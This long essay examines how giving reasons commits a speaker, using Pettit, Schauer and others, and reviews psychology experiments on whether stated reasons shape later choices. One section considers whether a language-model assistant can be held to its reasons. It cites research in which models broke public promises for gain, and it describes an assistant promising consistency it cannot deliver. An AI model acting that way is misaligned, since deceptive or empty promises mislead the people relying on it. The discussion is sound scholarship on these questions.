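How strongly a speaker commits herself to an attitude depends on how she mentions it. Philip Pettit, in his 2019 lecture *Minds that speak form commitments and community*, sorts the ways of mentioning an attitude by the excuses they leave open to her.

Suppose the new vegetarian says, "Going by how I've behaved lately, I seem to care about animals." She is reporting on her own mind as she might report on someone else's. If she later orders a steak, she can say the evidence about herself misled her, or that she has changed since. Pettit observes that a speaker who can excuse herself so easily will not convince many people.

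She could say instead, "The way farms treat animals is wrong." She is now making up her mind about farms, and anyone can see that she believes her own judgment, so she gives up the excuse of having misread herself. Pettit calls this avowing an attitude and compares it to a bet on oneself. If she says "I promise not to eat meat this year", she makes a pledge and also gives up the excuse of having changed her mind. Only practical obstacles can then excuse her.

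| What the speaker does | "I misread my own mind" | "I have changed my mind" | "Something prevented me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an attitude | open | open | open |
| Avows an attitude | closed | open | open |
| Pledges an action | closed | closed | open |

Pettit thinks listeners treat avowal as the default, so a speaker who is only reporting has to say so. He also argues that nobody can pledge a belief or a preference, because both have to stay open to revision in light of new evidence and considerations. A person who promised to keep believing something whatever she learned would not be treating it as a belief.

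This suggests that Altay and Mercier overstate how binding a justification is when they compare it to a promise. The vegetarian's reason consists of a belief about farms and a preference for sparing animals. On Pettit's account, she can avow the belief and the preference but cannot pledge them. She is free to read more about farming, decide she was wrong, and order the steak. But she must really have changed her mind, and she can hardly claim that at dinner if she was repeating her ethical concerns at lunch.

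Pettit's distinction also separates Bortolotti's two shoppers, who each say they chose a pair of stockings because it was the brightest. Roberto meant to report what had caused his choice. If he picks a dull pair next time, he can say he was wrong about what caused his earlier choice. Swati offered brightness as something that made the pair a good choice, so the same excuse would be irrelevant for her. If avowal is the default, though, a shop assistant who heard only the words would probably treat both as committed to liking bright stockings.

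### How little a single reason settles

Pettit adds that avowing a belief is a real bet only if the speaker's behavior could show that she doesn't hold it. A single reason is often consistent with a great deal of behavior.

It says nothing about weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that Priya's absence on Fridays costs the team 3 points, and call the weight that the manager gives to a two-hour commute *w*. By letting her stay at home for that reason, he shows only that

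w > 3

Ana's absence would cost 8 points. If he refuses her, his two decisions together show that

3 < w < 8

For a colleague with the same commute whose absence would mean a loss of 5 points, the manager could give either answer and be consistent with everything he has done so far. But suppose Tom's absence would mean a loss of only 2. The manager could refuse him only if *w* were less than 2, and his reason and first decision already require *w* to be greater than 3. They therefore settle Tom's case, but leave most of the harder cases open until the manager has decided a few more.

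The reason also allows exceptions, and moral particularists think it allows so many that the search for general principles is hopeless. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) sets out their view that reasons depend on context in ways no finite statement can capture. A long commute might count in favor of working from home for Priya and not count at all for Tom. Schauer's argument can accommodate some of this because he claims only that the commitment is presumptive. The manager doesn't have to list every exception in advance, but he does have to name the one that applies when Tom asks, because without that requirement his reason would commit him to nothing.

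The manager can also redescribe his reason with each new request, until it fits nobody except Priya. When Tom applies, the manager might say he meant Priya's unreliable train. When someone else with an unreliable train applies, the manager might mention that Priya also changes at a difficult station.

American administrative law has a rule against a similar change of reasons. Under the *Chenery* decision, a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds on which the agency acted, so the agency's lawyers cannot defend it with a better reason they thought of later. The rule limits how an agency defends a past decision, but not how it decides new cases. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that the rule is too rigid, because relying on a later reason is sometimes sensible. The same is true at work, where the manager may have explained himself badly at first and be honestly trying to do better.

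Even with all this latitude, the manager can still go back on his reason. He would do so by refusing Tom without naming any difference, or by telling Ana that commutes are irrelevant when he could have said that something else outweighed hers. He would also do so by relying on differences that he ignores elsewhere, for instance by calling Tom too junior when Priya is at the same grade. In each case he has stopped treating the commute as a reason, and no choice of weight or wording makes his decisions consistent.

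Much less behavior counts as breaking a reason than one might expect, and this affects how to interpret experiments. In the invented coffee study, some people who cited ethics later chose the cheap coffee over the more expensive ethical one. Some of them may have dropped their reason, but others may have kept it and found the extra cost too high, as the manager did with Ana. To show that people broke a reason, an experimenter needs a later choice in which the reason clearly applies and nothing new weighs against it.

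### Who would be committed?

Suppose the employer hands these requests to an assistant built on a language model. On Monday it recommends giving Priya her Fridays because of her commute. On Wednesday, in a new conversation, it recommends refusing Tom, whose case is the same, and doesn't mention commuting. Has anyone gone back on a reason?

Schauer's argument applies only to a party that still exists when the next case arises. A court qualifies even though its judges retire, because the institution keeps its old opinions and treats them as its own. Brandom's account applies only to a speaker who can answer a challenge by defending or withdrawing a claim. Pettit's bet and the reputation that Altay and Mercier describe both require a speaker with something to lose.

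The single conversation is best at meeting challenges. If Priya's manager objects on Monday that her commute is really forty minutes, the model can read both the objection and its own recommendation, and revise the recommendation. But that conversation is over by Wednesday, and nothing in the new one refers to it unless someone has copied its contents across. It is also hard to say what a conversation stands to lose, since closing the window doesn't take away anything it was trying to keep.

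The assistant character is a more natural candidate, since people mean the character when they say that Claude or ChatGPT told them something. It keeps its name and manner from one conversation to the next, and its reputation can suffer. But Tom cannot challenge it about Priya, because in his conversation it has no access to what it said about her. The character is more like the role of shop clerk than a particular clerk. Customers who found that a shop's clerks contradicted one another would complain to the shop.

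Someone might also object that the model is only playing the character. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of how language models handle the norms of assertion, groups acting with quoting and reciting, as acts in which the speaker doesn't present the content as her own claim. An actor who promises marriage on stage, for example, isn't committed to marrying anyone. But a theater audience knows it is watching a play, whereas the employee asking to work from home on Fridays is making a real request and will get a real answer. If the assistant is playing a part, the employer is using the performance to run its office, so the employer seems to be the party to hold accountable.

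The weights are the same on Monday and Wednesday, so they last long enough to hold a commitment. But they can generate thousands of conversations at once, and because the model picks its words partly at random, it will cite the commute in some and the needs of the team in others. If every such reason committed the weights, almost any later answer would honor one commitment and break another.

The weights also don't change when someone challenges the model during use. A developer can change them afterwards by further training, which might look like correction. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that such training falls short of how people learn norms, which is by taking part in practices where others sanction and correct them. On this view, the model acquires statistical associations but doesn't learn to respond to a norm as a norm.

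That leaves the company, which here could mean the developer or the employer. The employer meets all the requirements, since it will still exist next month, can hear Tom's complaint and reverse the decision, and can lose staff and goodwill. Pettit argues that a group can form a mind distinct from the minds of its members, authorize someone to speak for it, and be fit to be held responsible in its own right. *Groups with minds of their own making* describes his test for being a person as the ability to "speak for oneself", which rests on a capacity to make up one's mind. If the employer tells its staff that the assistant's decisions are the employer's own, it has authorized the assistant much as it once authorized the manager.

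The developer is less directly involved. It trained the model, but it has never taken a position on commutes and may not know about Priya and Tom.

Several philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy that speaks for its owner, so that the owner takes on the commitments. Löhr argues that this sort of solution fails in general, because commitments in speech hold between particular speakers and hearers, and users cannot make sense of their exchanges without attributing the commitments to the chatbot itself. He imagines a household assistant, Alexa 2.0, that offers a recipe for two when the user is expecting five friends, then promises to find a better one. The user waits for Alexa to do it and doesn't think of asking the manufacturer.

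He seems right about that case. Nobody at the manufacturer decided anything about the recipe, and it would be odd to say it owed the user a lasagna. But an employer decides who works where whether or not it uses software, and it owed its staff consistent treatment before it bought the assistant. The proxy view works best when an organization is already responsible for the decision, and worst in private conversation, where only the user and the machine are involved.

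A record of earlier decisions would change part of this, because an assistant could then look up Priya's case when Tom applied. Without such a record, an assistant that tells Priya's manager "I'll treat every long commute the same way from now on" is offering something it cannot deliver. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies replies of this kind, in which an agent relies on an ability that its deployment doesn't give it. The paper draws on the old point that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot do what she promises. It also cites research in which models broke public promises for gain in strategic settings. Breaking a promise that one could have kept is a different failure. A model with no access to its earlier decisions hasn't gone back on its word about commutes, because it could not make a sound promise about them without that access.

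### Can a language model assert anything?

All this assumes that a model can give a reason. Brandom holds that giving a reason means making a claim. If he is right, a model that cannot make claims cannot give reasons, however convincing its sentences look.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They include the second requirement because they regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms. If a model has only learned to continue text, its outputs do not have the function of describing things. Further training for correct or well-grounded answers may give them that function, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that others still cannot sanction the model, so it does not assert.

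Much then depends on what counts as a sanction. Tom could tell the assistant that it has treated him unfairly, and it might apologize and change its recommendation. His rebuke is a sanction if any rebuke that changes what the speaker does counts as one, though its effect ends with the conversation. It probably isn't a sanction if a sanction must deprive the speaker of something that matters to it. Tom's complaint might also reach the developer, who could use it in training a later model. But then the developer decides whether anything happens, and Butlin and Viebahn require that the agents who interact with the system be able to sanction it.

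The assistant's apology may not be a real one. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out that people apologize to take responsibility and to repair trust. They argue that chatbots produce the wording of apologies because they echo what humans say, and that there are grounds for thinking chatbots are not the kind of agent that can apologize. If so, the assistant cannot make amends to Tom, though it can correct its recommendation to him.

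Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than Butlin and Viebahn. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a model's sentences would have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. On that view, the assistant never said anything about Priya's commute. At most, the manager found a reason in its output, and nobody gave that reason until he repeated it.

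*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses Brandom's terms to argue against commitment in language models. People keep score of a model's outputs by challenging them and drawing conclusions from them, but the model does not keep score of anyone. The paper adds that standing in a conversation is something people confer on one another by how they keep score, not a capacity that a system has or lacks.

That argument can be questioned on two points. First, models can often say who claimed what within a conversation and point out a contradiction. This looks like scorekeeping, so the paper needs to explain what is still missing. Second, if people confer standing, they could presumably confer it on a model, as the law does on companies. A defender could answer that companies keep score through their employees, who understand what it is to owe someone an explanation. That is a real difference, but it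 again appeals to a capacity, which the paper says is not what matters.

*The Polite Liar* (2025), by contrast, holds that models do make assertions but systematically lack justification for them. For example, a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar presents itself as knowing the time and leads the user to rely on it. This criticism makes sense only if the norms of assertion apply to models, and a critic of Butlin and Viebahn could say that people already treat models as subject to those norms.

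In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) propose a middle position, that chatbots are "proto-assertors", a category they draw from the way assertion develops. They find the considerations on both sides weighty, but reject two popular compromises, that chatbots assert on someone else's behalf and that people merely pretend that chatbots assert. People hold small children to their words before the children can fully answer for them, though they hold them to less than they would an adult. If chatbots resemble children in this respect, a model could be answerable for a reason to some degree. The comparison may be limited, however, because people hold a child to her word partly in the expectation that she will remember the occasion and grow up, and a model may do neither.

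Löhr argues that either chatbots don't really speak, and we have no words for what they do, or we need to broaden our idea of responsibility to fit them. He prefers to broaden it. For Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, whether LLMs speak depends on the framework one uses. Leighton also notes that theories built around human speakers often don't fit systems that talk fluently without a human kind of mind.

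Some writers would allow models to perform some speech acts but not others. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) notes that some deny models speech acts altogether, while others allow them only assertions. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports a related view from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that statements can be appropriate for a conversational system but promises are not, because the system lacks a body and a psychology. Reasons are hard to place in any such division. "Her commute takes two hours" is a statement, but if Schauer is right, offering it as the reason for a decision also implies something about the next decision. A system that may state but not promise could report the length of Priya's commute, but it isn't clear that it could give that as its reason for letting her stay at home.

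Even if the skeptics are right, an assistant that contradicts itself within one conversation can at least be criticized as inconsistent. Suppose an employment handbook recommends home working for people with long commutes on page 10 but ignores long commutes on page 200. A reader can fairly call the handbook inconsistent without thinking it owes her an apology. The same criticism applies to the assistant, which, unlike a handbook, can reply and correct itself. This is roughly the weaker sort of commitment that remains if Laurier's doubts about Brandom are sound. Tom would still have to go to his employer to find someone who owes him an answer.

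## Does stating a reason change what people do next?

The manager who let Priya work from home because of her commute may owe Tom an answer. An experiment could test whether giving that reason also makes him more likely to say yes to Tom. Psychologists have run related experiments since the 1950s, and their best-known conclusion is that people come to believe what they have said and like what they have chosen. That seems roughly right, but the effects are much smaller than some early studies suggested. Very few of the experiments varied the reason people gave, and most measured attitudes a few minutes later rather than behavior.

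### Two routes from a statement to an attitude

In his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when what they say conflicts with what they believe, and that they try to reduce it. Suppose the manager privately thinks commutes are none of his business, but has told the team that a long one is a good reason to stay at home. He can't easily take back what he said, but he can relieve the discomfort by deciding that commutes matter after all.

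Ten years later, Daryl Bem explained the same changes without assuming that people feel any discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behavior, much as an observer would. The manager remembers citing the commute without being made to, and concludes that he must care about commutes.

Both theories predict that a speaker's view will change less when something external explains what she said. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell someone else that a tedious experiment had been interesting. Those who received $1 later rated it as more interesting than those who received $20 did. Festinger's explanation was that the $20 justified the lie, so people felt less discomfort about telling it. Bem's was that a lie told for $20 is weak evidence of what the liar thinks. If the personnel department had ordered the manager to cite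 the commute, both theories would predict a smaller change in his own view.

The theories differ over whether people who speak against their own view change their minds because they feel torn. Evidence that they do would support Festinger. But neither theory directly predicts what the manager will do when Tom applies, because that also depends on whether the manager's new attitude guides his next decision.

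### Writing against one's own view

Researchers later varied people's freedom to refuse instead of the payment. In the usual version of this method, called induced compliance, students write an essay in favor of something they oppose. Researchers tell some students that they can choose whether to write it, and simply tell others to start. In published studies, the students who could refuse typically ended up more favorable than the others to the position they had defended.

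*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this result, with 4,898 students recruited through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It was based on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had ten people in each group and found an effect of *d* = 2.40. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large, so 2.40 is very large.

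In most of the laboratories, the essay was about tuition fees. The students had usually rated a fee increase at least a week earlier, in a survey that also covered other topics. In the laboratory, they read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase, already had enough arguments against it, and now wanted arguments in favor, whatever the writer's own opinion. They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. Before they began, the experimenter reminded one group that taking part was voluntary and had them sign a form saying so. A second group got no reminder. A third group, also free to refuse, proposed other topics for future committees.

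| What the students did | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy before | Support after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, free to refuse | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Argued for it, told to do so | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

(Support is also on a nine-point scale. Some students gave no earlier rating, so the columns do not subtract exactly.)

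Students who were free to refuse did feel freer, but their support for the policy was no different from that of the other group who argued for it (*d* = −0.03, 95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Students who argued for the policy supported it more afterwards than students who wrote about something else (*d* = 0.26).

Measured as a change from the earlier rating, the effect of the essay was

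1.00 − 0.47 = 0.53 points

on the nine-point scale. Nearly half of the apparent change therefore has nothing to do with arguing for the policy, since it also occurred in students who had written about other topics. And those who had argued for the policy were still firmly against it, with an average of 2.6 out of 9.

Neither theory explains this well. Students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort, and much more conflict, than those who wrote about other topics, which Bem's theory does not predict. But the students who felt most uncomfortable were the least favorable to the policy afterwards, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort had caused the change.

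They also discuss a simpler possibility, self-persuasion, which the experiment cannot rule out. A student who spends five minutes looking for arguments for higher fees may find one or two she thinks are fairly good. The arguments then change her mind slightly, and it doesn't matter that she wrote them down herself.

The debate student, who drew her side by lot and then started buying fairly traded goods, was meant to show that reasons can move a speaker who never committed herself to them. The students who had to argue for higher fees were in almost the same position, and their attitudes changed as much as anyone's. But the students who were free to refuse had also been asked for arguments regardless of their own opinion. Nobody in the experiment said, "I support higher fees, and here is why." The experiment therefore can't show whether a reason affects people more when they give it as their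 own, as the manager did.

The study falls short of the ideal test in other ways too. The experimenters varied whether students argued for the policy but not which arguments they used. They measured students' attitudes immediately after the essay and did not later ask them to vote on fees or sign a petition about them.

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who were simply told to write still rated their freedom to refuse at about the middle of the scale. If these students felt fairly free, they may have experienced dissonance too, and then the two groups would not differ. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), members of the same team, concede in their reply, *When Replication Fails*, that the rating was higher than in most earlier studies. But they found nine earlier studies with even higher ratings, whose researchers had interpreted the results as support for dissonance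 theory.

Other critics reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer had changed their views more. That fits dissonance theory, but Sleegers and colleagues offer another explanation. Students with strong views about fees might be harder to persuade, and might also feel less free because they resent the task.

They especially doubt the suggestion that a short unrelated task at the start of the session weakened the effect. People are nearly always in the middle of something, such as washing dishes or feeding a baby. If a few minutes of another activity can remove the effect, it is hard to see when the effect would matter in ordinary life.

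The older literature is not a strong counterweight. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier studies that used the essay task and varied freedom of choice. The median study had 13.5 people per group, and no research team had registered its plan in advance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of average size for social psychology, a researcher needs about 86 people per group, and none of the 104 studies had that many. With groups this small, only large differences reach statistical significance, so if journals mainly print significant results, the published effects will be too big. The replication does not refute dissonance theory, and its authors say so. But it removes most of the support that this method gave to the idea that a freely made statement has a special hold on the speaker. (Researchers have since given similar essay tasks to language models.)

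### Liking what one has chosen

In the other classic method, the free-choice paradigm, people rate a set of items, choose between pairs of them, and then rate them all again, without making any argument. Ratings typically rise for the chosen items and fall for the rejected ones. Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe this effect as highly robust, after more than sixty years of research.

For most of that time, researchers overlooked a flaw in the method, which Keith Chen and Jane Risen described in a series of papers from 2008. Ratings are imprecise. Suppose someone likes Greece at 4.3 and Thailand at 3.7, but can only answer in whole numbers and rates both as 4. She picks Greece because she likes it more, so her choice shows a preference that her ratings missed. The next time she rates them, she has had more practice with the scale and gives Greece a 5 and Thailand a 4. The ratings have moved apart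 although her preferences haven't changed.

The study of Greece and Thailand that Cushman cites was designed to avoid this. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) asked 21 people to rate 80 vacation destinations. They then told participants that pairs of destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose by pressing a left or right button, but only strings of symbols flashed up. After each press, the computer revealed a pair of names and marked the one on the side the person had picked. Since no names appeared before the press, the choice could not express any existing preference.

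People still gave higher ratings than before to the destinations they thought they had chosen, while their ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the choice, and ratings did not change. As Sharot and colleagues note, both theories can explain this. A person who didn't choose has nothing to feel uneasy about and learns nothing about herself. *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, a later study of arbitrary choices between faces, takes the result to suggest that the act of choosing may strengthen commitment to the chosen option.

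How big was the effect? Cushman puts it at 0.06 of a point on a six-point scale, which is tiny. Someone could also describe it as a medium-sized effect without changing any of the data. The test statistic for the rise was 2.4, and dividing it by the square root of the number of people gives a standardized effect of

2.4 / √21 ≈ 0.52

The two figures measure different things. The second compares the average rise with how much the rise varied between people. That variation was small because each person's figure was an average over about thirty choices. A shift can therefore be quite consistent across people and still be too small to affect where any of them goes on vacation. People who disagree about whether choice changes preferences "a lot" are partly disagreeing about which figure to use.

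Sharot accepted part of the criticism. Medical Xpress' *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (2010) quotes her as saying that the effect was "much smaller" than in studies where people can see what they are choosing. So some of the usual shift comes from preferences people already had.

Other researchers have since corrected for the flaw in various ways. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no evidence that selective publication explained the effect. This is much better support than the essay task now has. However, the studies were small, averaging about 51 people each, and none of these results comes from a replication as large as the one for the essay task, so the true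 effect may well be smaller, though it is unlikely to be zero.

The shift may last for years. Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, asked people to choose openly between destinations and contacted them again about three years later. When people had initially rated the two destinations equally, they still rated the one they chose higher than they had before choosing. This is weak evidence for a surprising claim, because only nine of the original nineteen people took part in the follow-up.

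The same study shows the flaw in the old method. A comparison group rated the destinations twice, with a computer making the choices in between, and chose for themselves only at the end. They had already rated the destinations they later picked higher the second time. The rise was larger, however, among people who had made their own choices between ratings.

This evidence is about how much people like an option after choosing it, and they never had to say why they chose it. If the manager comes to like home working more because he once approved it, he may approve it for Tom too, but not because of the reason he gave. Rating imaginary vacations is also quite different from making a decision with real consequences.

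### What happens when people have to give reasons

A smaller body of research treats reasons as the variable. Itamar Simonson argued in 1989 that people who are unsure what they want pick the option with the best reasons behind it. For example, shoppers might be choosing between a cheap, ordinary coffee and a good one that costs more. Adding a third coffee that costs even more than the good one and tastes slightly worse tends to raise the good coffee's share. Hardly anyone buys the third coffee, but it gives shoppers an easy argument for the good one, which beats it on both price and taste. If the third coffee is instead the best and most expensive, the good coffee's share also tends to rise, because it becomes a compromise. Simonson found that both effects tended to be stronger in people who expected to justify their choices to others.

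Briley, Morris and Simonson (2000) showed that asking people for reasons can push their choices in opposite directions. When participants chose between products without explaining why, Hong Kong Chinese and North Americans picked the compromise option about equally often. When they had to explain their choices, the Hong Kong participants picked it more often and the North Americans less often. Their written reasons differed in the same way, and this accounted for the difference in choices. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared Americans with Japanese participants, and European Americans with Asian Americans.

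This fits Mercier and Sperber's view of reasons fairly well. People who have to explain themselves look for a reason their listeners will accept, and what listeners accept varies from place to place. But in these experiments, having to give a reason affected only the choice being explained. Cushman, in his response to commentators, calls this antecedent rationalization. His example is a diner who has already eaten too much but is drawn to cake, and decides that Lisa would be disappointed if he didn't have some on her birthday. Neither Simonson nor Briley and colleagues tested whether giving a reason affects later choices, such as whether the diner would eat cake at the next birthday because of what he said at this one.

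In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect of a clearly inferior option when numbers described the options, but generally not when people saw pictures or tried the products. Three comparisons support the result about compromise in different cultures, but all three come from one paper.

Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) followed people for longer. They asked students to evaluate art prints and humorous posters and choose one to take home. Half of the students first thought about why they liked or disliked each poster. These students chose humorous posters more often than the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

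Wilson and colleagues thought that some qualities are easier to put into words than others. It is easy to say why a joke is funny and hard to say what is good about a painting, so students who looked for reasons found more of them for the joke posters. They adopted the attitude that those reasons supported and chose accordingly. But after the poster had been on the wall for a few weeks, their original feelings about it returned.

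This result counts against the idea that people grow into their reasons. The students had found the reasons themselves, acted on them, and lived with the result, which is more than most participants in these experiments do. Dissonance theory predicts that they would defend their choice, and perhaps they did to some extent, but they were still less happy with it than students who had never looked for reasons. The experiment was small, about the size that Sleegers and colleagues criticize, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it does show how a reason might change one choice without affecting the next. The new vegetarian, for example, could talk herself out of meat at lunch and find by the end of the month that she misses it.

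The most encouraging result for causal binding comes from a study of hiring. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a man and a woman for police chief, one of them streetwise and the other with more formal education. People tended to say the job called for street experience when the man was the streetwise candidate, and they gave education more importance when he was the educated one. They changed the job's requirements in the man's favor but did not think less of the woman's abilities.

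In a further experiment, some participants had to commit to hiring criteria before they learned each candidate's sex, and the bias disappeared. This was partly because they couldn't tailor the criteria to favor the man. But they did learn the candidates' sex before making their decision, and they could then have changed their minds about education, as the manager might by deciding that he had really meant Priya's unreliable train. That would have brought the bias back, so the criteria they had stated seem to have constrained their decisions to some extent.

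The people in this experiment stated their criteria before deciding, whereas the new vegetarian and the manager gave reasons for something they had already done. Uhlmann and Cohen also did not assign some people to say "education" and others to say "experience" and then compare their later decisions, and everything happened in one session. The finding about commitment comes from a single experiment, now two decades old, and depends on there being a bias to remove. In a group that no longer favored men as police chiefs, fixing the criteria early would appear to have no effect, even if people stuck to them.

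### Do justifications shape later decisions?

Uhlmann himself is cautious about how much such results show. In *Quantifying the prevalence and adaptiveness of behavioral rationalizations*, a commentary on Cushman's theory, Tierney and Uhlmann list several things that nobody has properly established, including whether justifications "take on a life of their own" and affect later actions. Justifications might instead merely help people cope for a moment, or be a by-product of whatever drives behavior.

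We know of one experiment that bears on this directly, by Uhlmann and colleagues (2009). Participants judged whether it was right to sacrifice some people to save others. They were more inclined to say that certain acts are wrong whatever their results when the victims were Black Americans, and that results are what count when the victims were white. In each case they stated this as a general principle. They then judged a second dilemma in which the victims' race was different, and they applied the principle they had stated the first time.

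This study comes closer to the ideal test than anything else here. The experimenters chose the victims' race at random, so chance influenced which principle people stated. That principle then predicted a later judgment in which race would otherwise have pushed them toward the opposite answer. If the principle had been only an excuse for the first answer, they could have dropped it.

But the first dilemma changed the verdict as well as the principle. Someone who has just refused to sacrifice one group may refuse to sacrifice the next just to give the same answer twice, or to avoid looking racist. In the invented coffee experiment, everyone makes the same first choice so that only the reason can explain a later difference. The dilemmas also measured opinions rather than actions, and Tierney and Uhlmann call for more studies of this kind.

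They doubt that such effects explain much of what people do. When researchers follow people over time, earlier attitudes predict later behavior far better than earlier behavior predicts later attitudes. So people may usually decide what they want and then do it.

They also see little sign that carrying a justification forward improves anyone's thinking. The victim's race should not have influenced the first judgment, so a principle that people adopted because of it is a poor guide to the second. They cite research in which people with negative associations about overweight people were more likely to favor higher insurance premiums for overweight employees, but defended the policy as a way to control costs, which hid where it came from. In the hiring study, people who rationalized their decisions discriminated more and thought of themselves as more objective.

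Cushman accepts that standard laboratory methods usually produce small effects. He explains this with his earlier point that people can learn little from a choice made by chance, so a sensible person will barely change her opinion because of one. She should learn more from a real choice.

That argument predicts larger shifts when people choose openly than when they choose blindly, and Sharot did say that open choices produce larger shifts. But the flaw that Chen and Risen found would produce the same pattern, because open choices reveal preferences that people already had. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to find choices that come from a useful habit or instinct, correct for existing preferences, and check whether the shift is still larger than after a random choice. Until someone does this, Cushman has a good explanation of why laboratory effects might understate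 the real ones, but no measurement of them. He leaves it to future experiments to find out how often self-benefitting rationalization happens and how strong it is.

Cushman has a better answer to the argument about attitudes and behavior over time. In his theory, rationalization improves people's beliefs and desires, which would be pointless if these didn't guide action. If people reasoned for most of the day and rationalized only occasionally, attitudes would usually precede behavior in the data, as Tierney and Uhlmann report. Cushman compares rationalization to sleep, which takes up only part of the day but affects everything people do while awake.

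The evidence they cite against him supplies a step that dissonance and self-perception theory both leave out, the one from attitude to behavior. If attitudes predict later behavior well, anything that really changes an attitude should have some effect on what people do. The earlier step, from the statement to the attitude, is weaker. An essay that moves support for a policy by half a point on a nine-point scale, to 2.6, will probably not change many votes.

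### How the claim spread

Outside psychology, people have drawn much stronger conclusions. *Cached Selves*, a 2009 post by Salamon and Rayhawk on the discussion site LessWrong, warns that almost anything you say or do without being visibly forced "can hijack your self-concept" for a long time. For example, a person who speaks kindly about her friends' poetry may come to overrate it. A newly promoted boss who tells his staff that rules are for the best may start to believe in rules.

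They described the $1 and $20 experiment and two others by Jonathan Freedman that measured behavior. In one, Freedman told boys aged seven to nine that it was wrong to play with an attractive toy robot, and added either a severe or a mild threat. Later a different adult told the boys they could play with the robot and left them alone with it. Most of the boys who had heard the severe threat played with it, but most of those who had heard the mild one did not, apparently because they could not attribute their earlier restraint to fear.

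In the other, Freedman and Scott Fraser had someone ask homeowners to put a large, ugly "Drive Safely" sign in their yards, and 19 percent agreed. Among homeowners who had accepted a three-inch sign two weeks earlier, 76 percent agreed. Nearly half agreed even if they had only signed a petition to "keep America beautiful". Salamon and Rayhawk found the petition result the most unsettling, because the petition was so trivial and had nothing to do with driving.

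These experiments measure what people did next, sometimes weeks later, which makes them more relevant than most. But nobody had to give a reason. An adult told the boys that playing was wrong, and the homeowners only agreed to a request. The figures for the signs are also unusually high for this kind of experiment. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of research on the technique in 1983, 26 years before the post. They found that the average effect was small and that many studies showed no effect.

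The post then suggested precautions readers could take, including avoiding petitions, telling people in advance that they often change their minds, and saying only things they wouldn't mind being consistent with. Over the following years, several dozen other LessWrong posts and comments linked to it, and at least one local group held a meeting about it.

In 2021 one of the authors added a note at the top of the post, saying that a large majority of "the priming studies" had probably failed to replicate, though the author had not looked into this in depth. Priming is the supposed effect of a passing stimulus, such as a word on a screen, on what people think or do next. The post discussed priming only as something related to its main subject, so the note does not cover whether the experiments on consistency replicated. The author still uses many of the precautions and finds them helpful, but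 asks readers who come to agree not to base their agreement on the studies.

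## Does a reason that was never the real one still guide later choices?

A student who explains why she likes a poster may well be giving her real reason. To study the effects of an invented reason, researchers need people to explain a choice that the reason cannot have produced. In Sweden in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues did this with a card trick.

### Switching the choice

The experimenter shows the participant two photographs of women's faces for a few seconds and lays them face down, and the participant points to the one she finds more attractive. Usually the experimenter slides that card to her. But on a few trials, each photograph has a second card hidden behind it showing the other face, and the experimenter gives her the face she rejected. She looks at it and explains why she chose it.

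In that first experiment, participants pointed out only 13 percent of the switches at the time. In most of the other cases, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Researchers call this failure to notice a switch "choice blindness." It makes confabulation unusually easy to identify. If a man picked a dark-haired woman and, after the switch, says he chose the woman in the photo because he likes blondes, that can't be the reason for his original choice.

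In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tried the trick in a supermarket. Shoppers compared two jams or two teas and said which they preferred. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers, and the shoppers sampled what they thought was their choice again and explained it. In later experiments, researchers altered people's answers to moral and political surveys, and researchers have since tried similar switches on language models.

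### Choosing again

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether accepting the wrong photograph affects later choices. Forty people chose a face from each of 15 pairs and explained six of their choices. For three of those six, they were holding the face they had rejected. They then chose from all 15 pairs again, with no swaps and no explanations.

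Participants caught 11 percent of the switches immediately and another 9 percent when they rated the faces soon afterwards. They said at the end of the experiment that something had seemed strange about another 13 percent. They did not notice the remaining two thirds.

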